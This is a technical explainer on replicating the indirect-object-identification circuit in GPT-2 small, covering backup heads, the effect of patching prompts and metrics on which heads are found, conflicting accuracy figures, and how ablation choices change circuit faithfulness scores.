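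Most of the backup heads don't quite fit either of two proposed descriptions. Gong and colleagues call them dormant, but some already copy names in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of something already active, but the heads become so much more important after the knockout that this description leaves out most of what they do.

Neither experiment tests what the backup heads are for. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text these heads sometimes move names even without ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier, normally act on it first.

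Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer revises a provisional answer in the residual stream to reduce its error. If an earlier head fails, the answer still needs the same correction and a later head can supply it, so no head would have to exist as a spare. They also note that, in their experience, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the hypothesis describes at most part of what the model does.

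McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 also reduces the intact model's overall prediction error on web text. Removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They don't know why training produced such a head, but suggest that it could curb overconfidence or correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

Data from training runs give the second idea some support. In smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls back. Over the training of four models, the suppression broadly grew and shrank with this excess. They observed only a correlation, so they can't say that one caused the other.

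The same study found that compensation on IOI weakens as models grow. When the researchers removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the model restored about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12. If training selected for robustness, one might expect larger models to compensate more, since they have more room for backup heads. Suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model also has much more suppression to release.

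## How prompts and metrics change which heads appear

Patching requires researchers to choose a corrupted prompt and a metric. It can detect a head only if the head's output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts and that difference changes the metric. Both choices therefore affect which heads researchers find, even when they use the same weights and bug-free code.

### What each corrupted prompt keeps constant

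Researchers have corrupted IOI prompts in three main ways. The TransformerLens notebook replaces S2 with the other name, while the Redwood team replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also tried Gaussian noise in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, adding random numbers to a name's embedding, its vector at the model's input. The table applies each method to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

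| Method | Corrupted prompt | What stays constant | What patching can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap S2 | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Everything before S2, and the fact that one name occurs twice | Heads that act before S2, and heads that signal only that some name has occurred twice |
| Three unrelated names | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | The grammar, and the fact that these three words are names | Heads that recognise names or make the model expect one |
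| Gaussian noise on S2 | The original words, with noise on the second "John" | Every other word, and the position of S2 | Heads that act before S2 |

Swapping S2 changes only which name occurs twice, so the resulting heatmaps are easy to read. According to the notebook, however, these prompts also fix the positions of the two opening names, and a further comparison could swap them. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is still "Mary", but her name is in a different position. Patching between this prompt and the original finds heads that carry a name's location and misses heads that carry only its identity.

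*How to use and interpret activation patching* lists the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to "John" but still puts the indirect object before the other name. A replicator who also runs a prompt that moves the indirect object without changing the name can tell whether a head depends on identity, location or both.

Replacing the names in a prompt with three unrelated ones removes both the original names and the repetition. This detects more heads, including the previous token heads, but a large effect doesn't show what information a head was carrying. The guide therefore recommends small prompt changes for exploration and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit.

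Gaussian noise requires the least preparation because it doesn't need a matching name with the same number of tokens. But the noisy vector doesn't correspond to any word, so the model receives an input unlike anything in its training data. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. In work on factual recall, the model sometimes still gave the right answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than usual. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

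### The same four heads under six datasets

The Redwood team's study of the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) shows how much the choice of prompt can matter. These heads carry both the identity of the repeated name and the location of its first occurrence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues altered IOI prompts in three ways:

- They replaced both names with random ones but kept the pattern, so the subject's new name still occurred twice.
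- They swapped the positions of IO and S1.
- They replaced S2 with IO, which made the indirect object the repeated name.

By combining these changes, they built datasets for every combination of location (original or swapped) and name (original, unrelated or the other name in the sentence). They then ran the model on ordinary IOI prompts, with the four heads' outputs copied from each dataset in turn. The logit differences were:

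| Repeated name in the source prompt | Original location | Swapped location |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Patching lowers the logit difference by 1.10, or 31%, with an unrelated name in the original location, and by 6.71 with both name and location inverted. The second effect is six times as large, even though the heads and the metric are the same.

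The notebook's corrupted prompt belongs in the bottom-right cell. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appears. This probably helps the S-inhibition heads stand out in the notebook's heatmap.

ABC prompts don't belong in any of the six cells because they don't repeat a name. The random-name prompts still contain a repeated name, so the heads still have a location to pass on. A replicator who takes "random names" to mean ABC prompts would be running a different experiment.

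Changing only the names in the prompts would also hide nearly all of the effect of the duplicate token and induction heads, which mostly supply information about position. Someone who tried only those prompts could reasonably conclude that these early heads contribute little to the task.

The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to these results, 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok, underestimates all six measured values, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 0.10. This could mean that the model slightly favours IO for reasons that don't depend on these four heads, perhaps because some information about the repetition reaches the name movers by another route.

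### Four measures of success

Replicators have used at least four measures on this task. The logit difference compares only the two names. IO probability is the probability of the right name among all possible next tokens. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which IO is the most likely token of all. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the model's whole output distribution P with the one from the clean run:

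D_KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) × ln(P_clean(t) / P(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the distributions are identical.

The notebook's prompt about a bottle of milk shows how these measures can disagree. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, "John" has 15.35 and 4.54%, and all other tokens share the remaining 25.39%. Suppose an intervention lowers both names' logits by 2, which multiplies their weights in the softmax by e^−2, or 0.135. The new probability of "Mary" is

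(0.7007 × 0.135) / (0.7461 × 0.135 + 0.2539) = 0.095 / 0.355 = 0.27

The logit difference is still 2.74, but the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 70% to about 27%. The same arithmetic gives the results for two other interventions:

| Intervention | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from the original | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 70% | 0 | "Mary" |
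| Lower both names by 2 | 2.74 | 27% | 0.46 | "Mary" |
| Lower both names by 3 | 2.74 | 12% | 1.00 | "the" |
| Raise "John" by 2 | 0.74 | 54% | 0.16 | "Mary" |

Of the three changes, only raising the logit of "John" affects the logit difference, but it has the smallest effect on probability and KL divergence. Top-1 accuracy changes only when the logits of both names fall by 3, because "the" then overtakes "Mary". A head that causes any of these changes could therefore rank near the top under one metric and be absent under another.

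The Redwood team's results show a similar disagreement between metrics on real prompts. Adding a sentence that mentions the subject again raised the mean IO probability from 49% to 59%, but the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64. Most of the added probability must have come from words other than the two names. When the added sentence mentioned the indirect object instead, the logit difference fell by 65%, but the IO probability fell by only about 27%.

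The logit difference ignores heads that raise all names equally, which Zhang and Nanda argue is an advantage. They are right if the circuit only has to explain which name the model chooses. Explaining why "Mary" gets a probability of 70% would also require the heads that raise the probability of names in general, and a search by logit difference tends to miss those.

Top-1 accuracy is a poor guide for finding individual heads because it ignores any change that doesn't alter the most likely token. Counts of flipped answers have the same problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which patches IOI activations, reports both the fractional fall in the logit difference and the share of predictions that flip, and describes the logit measure as the better indicator of how well a patch works. Top-1 accuracy is more useful for judging whether a whole circuit can produce the answer.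 *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses it this way, counting a GPT-2 small circuit as correct only if its most likely token is the answer.

### Why probability can hide negative heads

Heads that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, can be hard to detect when the metric is probability. Copying the clean output of one of these heads into a corrupted run lowers the logit of "Mary". But if the corrupted prompt has already made "Mary" unlikely, the probability of "Mary" can't fall much further.

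Suppose a negative head lowers the IO logit by exactly 1. The starting probabilities below are averages that Zhang and Nanda measured on IOI prompts, and the rest follows from the softmax:

| Prompt | IO probability before | After lowering its logit by 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Gaussian noise on S2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| S2 swapped for IO | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
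| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 |

The logit changes by the same amount in every row, but the probability changes more than 700 times as much in the first row as in the last. With three unrelated names, no negative head could lower the probability by more than 0.0005. Zhang and Nanda found neither negative name mover when they used this corruption and measured probability, but they found negative heads when they measured the logit difference.

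This weakness affects searches that restore clean activations in a corrupted run. A replicator who instead removes a negative head from a clean run starts with an IO probability of about 0.48, which has plenty of room to rise.

### Which heads each combination finds

Zhang and Nanda tested these choices systematically, using 500 prompts from the Redwood team's generator and the team's own code. They corrupted S2, either by replacing it with IO or by adding noise, then restored one head's clean output at all positions and measured the effect. They repeated this for all 144 heads and three metrics. To avoid judging heatmaps by eye, they counted a head only if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. These are the heads that passed:

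| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
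| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With S2 swapped, the same five helpful heads appeared under all three metrics. The results differed only for head 11.10, which did not appear when the metric was probability. The mean effect on probability was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a negative head had to score below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. The lowest possible score was about −0.03, so to pass the threshold the head would have had to reduce the probability of IO almost to zero.

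The choice of metric mattered more with noise. Head 9.9, the largest contributor to the logit difference, passed only with the logit difference as the metric. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, passed with the logit difference and probability but not with KL divergence.

Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, but the longest list has only eight of the circuit's 26 heads. No list includes name movers 9.6 and 10.0, S-inhibition head 7.3 or induction head 6.9. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit also required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

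The TransformerLens notebook used the same kind of swap and the same logit difference, yet heads 3.0, 6.9 and 7.3 also stood out in its patching results. This is most likely because Nanda chose heads from plots, while the later study used a fixed cut-off. A cut-off based on standard deviations can exclude moderately important heads when a few others have very large effects, because those effects increase the standard deviation. The notebook's eight prompts may also explain some of the difference.

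### What noise does inside the model

Head 0.10 has the wrong sign in two rows of the table. It is a weaker duplicate token head that helps with the task in Wang and colleagues' analysis, but it appears to hurt performance under noise. Its effect is also negative when measured by logit difference, but too small to pass the cut-off. On clean prompts, the head attends from S2 to S1. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention largely disappears when noise is added to S2. Because 0.10 is in the first layer, it reads the noisy embedding directly.

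Zhang and Nanda also looked at where the name movers attend. On clean prompts, these heads give IO an average of 0.58 of their attention. When S2 is swapped, their attention pattern is the same, except that the two names trade roles. With noise, they give 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

Under the published circuit, attention would be divided whenever the model lacks information about which name occurs twice, so divided attention alone doesn't show that anything has broken. A better test is whether restoring the missing information repairs the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which carry the information these heads collect, and scored the result on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. The model recovered completely when the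 prompt had been corrupted by a swap, scoring 1.04, but scored only 0.49 when it had been corrupted with noise.

They suggest that the noise reaches the name movers by other routes, and they describe their evidence as tentative. The S-inhibition heads' attention may also be part of the problem, because restoring the heads' values doesn't restore where they attend, and a noisy S2 may attract less attention than a real name.

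Gaussian noise was less reliable for finding heads on another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, noise and word replacement found mostly different heads, and only those found by replacement largely matched earlier work. The relatively good agreement on IOI may therefore make noise look more reliable than it is.

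### Changing S1 and IO instead of S2

The choice of which name to corrupt made the largest difference. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda left S2 alone and corrupted S1 and IO, either by adding noise or by replacing them with unrelated names. With unrelated names, the example sentence might become "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now found all three name movers, including 9.6 and 10.0, which every earlier combination had missed. The exception was probability with replaced names, which found only 9.9. Only the logit difference also found the two negative name movers, and it did so with both kinds of corruption. No combination found any S-inhibition, duplicate token or induction heads, so this experiment alone would identify heads that copy names but would not show what determines which name the model copies.

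The S-inhibition heads disappear because restoring their clean output in this prompt hardly changes the logit of "Mary". Their output shifts the name movers' attention from the position of "John" to the position where "Mary" used to be. That position now contains "Alice", so the name movers copy "Alice". Restoring a name mover's own clean output does raise the logit of "Mary", because that output already contains "Mary".

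The ABC prompts that Wang and colleagues used also lack "Mary", but the team still found the S-inhibition heads because it patched in the opposite direction from Zhang and Nanda. Zhang and Nanda copied clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues copied ABC activations into a clean run to see what damages it. The clean run contains both "Mary" and "John", so the name movers start attending to "John" when they lose the S-inhibition signal.

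*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains this asymmetry with logic gates. If a component needs A *and* B, restoring A does nothing while B is still corrupted, but damaging either one breaks the behaviour. The name movers, for example, need both the S-inhibition signal and the names. If A *or* B is enough, restoring either one works, and damaging one does nothing while the other is intact. Name movers and their backups behave somewhat like this, although the backups recover only part of the loss. A report of a patching experiment should therefore say whether it restored or damaged components, as well as which corrupted prompt it used, because the prompt alone doesn't determine which heads can appear.

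### The recommendations and later work

Zhang and Nanda end with practical advice:

- Replace words with similar words where possible, and use Gaussian noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens won't line up.
- Use the logit difference, and generally avoid probability because it can miss negative components.
- Treat KL divergence as a reasonable alternative, since it tracks the full output.
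- Corrupt different tokens in turn, because each choice can expose different parts of the circuit.

The study dates from 2023, covers models of up to 6 billion parameters and tests only the direction from clean to corrupted. Its age matters little for IOI in GPT-2 small, whose weights haven't changed, but matters more when applying the advice to newer and larger models.

Later guides adopt much of this advice but add little independent evidence. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) repeats the warning about probability and credits it to Zhang and Nanda. Nanda also co-wrote the guide that explains the logic gates.

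Newer work supports the broader concern about prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested seven pairs of IOI variants on GPT-2 small and found no pair in which both circuits worked on each other's prompts. They used a different search method from the 2023 study, so their result isn't a direct retest of it.

The evidence supports using the logit difference as the main metric for this circuit. With this metric, both negative heads appeared under every corruption of S2, S1 and IO in the table and the follow-up experiment. Recording IO probability as well takes almost no extra computation, because both metrics come from the same logits. A large gap between the two results is a sign that an intervention has affected more than the choice between the two names.

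### Why one study reports 79.7% and another 99.3%

Published accuracy figures for GPT-2 small on IOI differ by almost 20 percentage points, partly because the studies define success differently. Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the indirect object's name a higher probability than the subject's on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit from May 2026, reports 79.7% accuracy. In that audit, the model generates three tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and succeeds only if the first word generated is the indirect object's name.

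The audit's figure can't be checked against the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, because theirs comes from the more lenient pairwise rule, which compares only the two names. The audit nevertheless describes its figure as within their reported range.

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates and 100 names, while the audit used four sentence forms, 29 names and eight objects, including "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Without the keys, its accuracy would have been 92.5%, so this one object accounts for about 13 of the 20 percentage points between the two published accuracy figures.

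The effect of the keys may come mainly from the scoring rule. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, as in "the keys to the car", so the model may often have continued with "the" instead of a name. It could still have given the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, in which case many of these failures would count as successes under the pairwise rule. The released predictions would show which word the model produced, and comparing the two names' logits on the same 45 prompts would settle whether the scoring rule explains most of the effect.

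The Redwood team's templates could hardly have produced this problem, because they introduce every object with "a", as in "gave a drink to", and a plural such as "keys" would be ungrammatical there.

The audit's prompts also came from a single random seed, which gave the lowest accuracy of the five tried. Across all five, accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7% and averaged 83.3%. The failure rate on prompts with keys as the object never fell below 75%, so the effect of that object is robust, although its exact size varies between seeds.

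The scoring rule also affected what the audit found inside the model. The audit looked for features that were more active on failed prompts, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features. The strongest feature had the label "cryptographic keys". Ablating it did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature also ranked first in only one of the five seeds. Once the audit excluded the keys prompts, the number of features clearly associated with failure fell from 146 to 5. Most of the original features therefore reflected a single word in the dataset and had little to do with how GPT-2 small distinguishes "Mary" from "John".

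## Scoring the whole circuit under different ablations

The last stage of a full replication tests the published heads together. The replicator ablates all the other heads and measures how much higher GPT-2 small's logit is for "Mary" than for "John". If the circuit contains what the model uses to produce this logit difference, the difference should stay close to the full model's 3.56.

### The 87% result

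The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* is a list of heads at particular positions. Head 9.9 belongs to it only at END, for example, and head 3.0 only at S2. The listed combinations are 1.1% of all the combinations of head and position in the model, so the test removes nearly everything that the attention layers do. It has four steps:

1. Run IOI prompts through the full model and record the average logit difference, F(M).
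2. Run ABC prompts and average every head's output at every position, separately for each template.
3. Run the IOI prompts again with these averages in place of the heads' outputs, except for the circuit's heads at their own positions. Let the MLPs and layer norms run as usual.
4. Record the new average logit difference, F(C).

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. They measured a gap of 0.46, so F(C) was about 3.10. Most later work quotes the result as a percentage:

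F(C) / F(M) × 100 = 3.10 / 3.56 × 100 = 87%

With only the circuit running, "Mary" is about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model. A higher percentage score is not always better, because a circuit that scores 113% is as far from the full model as one that scores 87%.

A good score also doesn't show that the list of heads is right. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the weaker early heads, and the gap between its logit difference and the whole model's was only 0.1. Leaving out the negative name movers probably helped, since they lower the logit difference. The full circuit also failed a completeness test, because removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole model very differently.

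### Six choices in the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such scores depend on the way researchers run the test. They identified six choices:

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, a head's separate inputs, neurons or sparse features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
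| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean or a resampled output | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices about ablation. The ACDC study, for example, resample-ablated edges at all positions, whereas Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit by mean-ablating nodes at specified positions.

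Ablating a node replaces a component's whole output, while ablating an edge replaces that output only where it feeds into one other component, as in path patching. Ablating a whole path is more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

The last two choices determine what counts as a good result. In a clean run, ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the model's performance, and ablating the circuit should destroy that performance. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should recover the right answer, but restoring clean activations everywhere else should not.

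Restoring the circuit is a more lenient test than ablating its complement. In a corrupted run, the restored heads can pass the clean signal to heads outside the circuit, which may then help produce the answer. Ablating the complement holds those outside heads at their ABC averages, so they can't contribute anything specific to the prompt.

### What changed the score on IOI

Miller and colleagues then varied the test on the IOI circuit. They report these effects:

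| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

The edge result is the most damaging for the published circuit. Wang and colleagues specified connections as well as heads, but their test ablated only the heads outside the circuit. All the connections among the 26 heads stayed intact, including ones that aren't in the circuit, such as the route from previous token heads to name movers. The 87% score therefore applies to a larger set of connections than the diagram shows.

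When Miller and colleagues ablated the unclaimed edges too, using mean ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. They think this setting best represents the original hypothesis. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they say the average was close to 150%.

On a prompt with a normal logit difference of 3.56, a score of 150% would mean a difference of 5.34. "Mary" would then be about 200 times as probable as "John", instead of 35 times. The isolated circuit favors the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so the diagram seems to leave out connections that normally reduce the logit difference.

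These connections may include those from the name movers to the negative name movers, which the published diagram omits. Through copy suppression, the negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit of a name that the name movers have promoted. An edge ablation that follows the diagram would cut this route, so 10.7 would suppress "Mary" less. It would also cut the route through which the name movers normally inhibit the backup heads. Both effects would raise the score. A replicator could test this guess by restoring those edges and scoring the circuit again.

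The effect of position is harder to interpret because its direction differs between circuits. On IOI, the score was consistently lower when the test treated all positions alike. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model, and its score was much lower when the test distinguished positions. They infer that the Python circuit does important work at positions that its description leaves out.

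### Averaging against resampling

Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.

Resampling removes the information about "Mary" but also inserts information about another name, because the output from a single ABC prompt may favour a name such as "Alice". An average over many ABC prompts favours no particular name.

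Miller and colleagues also tested a third circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as random guessing. When they resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacements favoured a wrong answer. The model had lost the same knowledge in both cases, so interpreting a circuit's accuracy requires knowing whether the ablation method puts failure at 33% or 0%.

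Variengien tested the IOI circuit by resampling, using a method called causal scrubbing, and found a much lower average logit difference of 1.85, or 50% of the original. Unlike ABC prompts, his replacement prompts repeat a name, so they can supply a complete but wrong answer. He also split the circuit's heads by query, key and value, as the circuit diagram does, which makes his test stricter than the one that gave 87%.

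The standard deviation in his test was 2.13, larger than the average. If the values followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about 19% of prompts, whereas the full model does so on 0.7%.

### How many ABC prompts to average

The IOI circuit's score rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. A replicator who averages over more prompts than Wang and colleagues did should therefore expect a score above 87%, even with the same circuit and scoring code.

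The original reference set seems to have been very small. Miller and colleagues describe it in their paper as around seven prompts per template, while in their LessWrong post they report that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect an oversight in the code. The public implementation divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, so a request for 100 prompts yields fewer than seven for each of the 15 templates. Wang and colleagues used a different codebase for their experiments, but Miller and colleagues think the code was likely copied across.

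They hypothesize that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many only removes information. In an average over four ABC prompts, each name keeps a quarter of its original weight, but with 100 prompts, a name that occurs once keeps only 1%. Resampling amounts to averaging over one prompt, so the hypothesis would also explain why resampling gives lower scores.

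The hypothesis needs another step to explain a lower average score. The logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John", and leftover names in the ablation average should favour each about equally often. This would make the scores of single prompts more variable without lowering the average score. To lower it, the leftover names must also interfere with the circuit's own heads, perhaps by disturbing where the name movers attend.

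The paper by Wang and colleagues contains a second, lower value for the same circuit. The circuit's logit difference was 2.62, or 74% of 3.56, before they removed the name movers cumulatively. A different sample of ABC prompts might account for some of the gap between the two values. A replicator who gets 74% hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### ABBA prompts, BABA prompts and single prompts

BABA prompts, in which the subject comes first, score consistently higher than ABBA prompts. The published score combines both orders, so it depends on how many of each the dataset contains. Testing only ABBA prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", should give a lower score than testing both orders.

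Scores differ far more between individual prompts than between the two groups. In the node-level test, the middle half of the prompts spans up to 50 percentage points, and the most extreme prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, because otherwise its high and low scores may be cancelling out.

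The spread also makes the order of the calculation important. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5:

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% or 112.5% |

Wang and colleagues first averaged the logit differences and then divided, which gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 150) / 2 = 112.5%. "The average share of the logit difference recovered" could describe either result.

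Dividing the averages is the same as weighting each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt. In the example, prompts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 150 = 90%. On IOI, averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score, so the circuit's percentages are evidently highest on prompts where the full model's logit difference is small.

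A peer reviewer of the original paper raised this point. The LessWrong post quotes Wang and colleagues' reply that the order makes no difference because averaging is linear. That is true for a difference between two logits, but dividing one difference by another isn't linear.

Miller and colleagues call the average of the percentages the more natural measure, but it is unreliable when the full model has almost no preference. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%, although the two differ by less than one logit. If the full model slightly prefers the wrong name, at −0.1, and the circuit prefers the right one, at 0.5, the score is −500%. A few such prompts can dominate the average, which presumably explains the scores in the tens of thousands.

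Dividing the averages is more stable, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the circuit is too low by 1 on one prompt and too high by 0.5 on the other, so the averages differ by only 0.25, or 10% of 2.5. The average size of the error is 0.75, or 30%. A replicator can report this second figure next to the usual score, since it needs no extra runs of the model and doesn't become extremely large when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero.

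### What zero ablation adds to the task

Mean ablation replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over ABC prompts. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine *which* name. Zero ablation removes that information from those heads, so the circuit would also have to establish that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names. They argue that asking for the best circuit for a set of prompts makes no sense without specifying how to isolate it.

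They support this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a program. At each position, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling that edge changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need it under resample ablation. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit needs it under zero ablation.

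The ACDC paper used the zero-ablation circuits for this model and a similar one as the correct answers, but its search algorithms used or approximated resampling. The algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuits. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuits as the correct answers and made all three algorithms work on edges, each one recovered the circuits perfectly. The same mismatch in ablations could affect studies that grade a search algorithm by whether it finds the 26 IOI heads.

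Using the logit difference as the metric complicates the argument about zero ablation on IOI. The logit difference doesn't change when the logits of both names rise equally, so a circuit that can't tell that a name comes next could still score well under zero ablation. Testing for that ability also requires measuring the probability of "Mary".

A reader replied to the post that "if you ask the question clearly enough, there's a correct kind of ablation". The reader explained that zero ablation is right for finding what would reproduce a behaviour from scratch, while mean ablation and resampling both approximate the model's typical behaviour over some set of prompts. Another objection was that averaging over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name. Miller and colleagues accepted both points and said their wording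 about mean ablation had been imprecise.

The reply is right about most of the choices. Suppose the stated question is whether the connections in the published diagram explain how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, given that a name comes next. Testing this requires ablating edges, because the claim is about connections, and doing so at specified positions, because the diagram includes them. It also requires ABC prompts, because they preserve the expectation of a name, and a large reference set if the aim is to remove information without adding any.

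But the setting that addresses that question gives a median well above 100%, rather than 87%. The 87% figure comes from a less demanding test of whether these heads are enough when all the connections between them remain. Making the question precise also doesn't settle how to summarise results across prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They ask how well the model could have performed without a component, and distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component normally carries. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information, as when a replacement from another prompt passes information about "Alice" to later layers. Only deletion indicates how much the component matters.

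Their method replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss and E is the average over prompts. For IOI circuits, the loss is the KL divergence between the two outputs. Li and Janson first set a to the component's average value, then improve it by gradient descent.

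On average, the optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the prompt. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Resampling picks a constant at random, so its average result can't be better than that of the optimal constant. Any extra damage from these methods must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than they do.

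The table compares ablation methods on single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. The middle column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method, for the median component. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from matched replacement, which replaces a component's activations with those from a copy of the prompt with different names.

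| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched replacement | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If zero ablation of a typical component causes a loss of 0.9, for example, replacing its output with the best constant causes a loss of only 0.1, so the other 0.8 comes from using zeros. Even the kind of average that Wang and colleagues used causes about three times as much loss as the best constant, although that figure is for ablating one component at a time, not a whole circuit.

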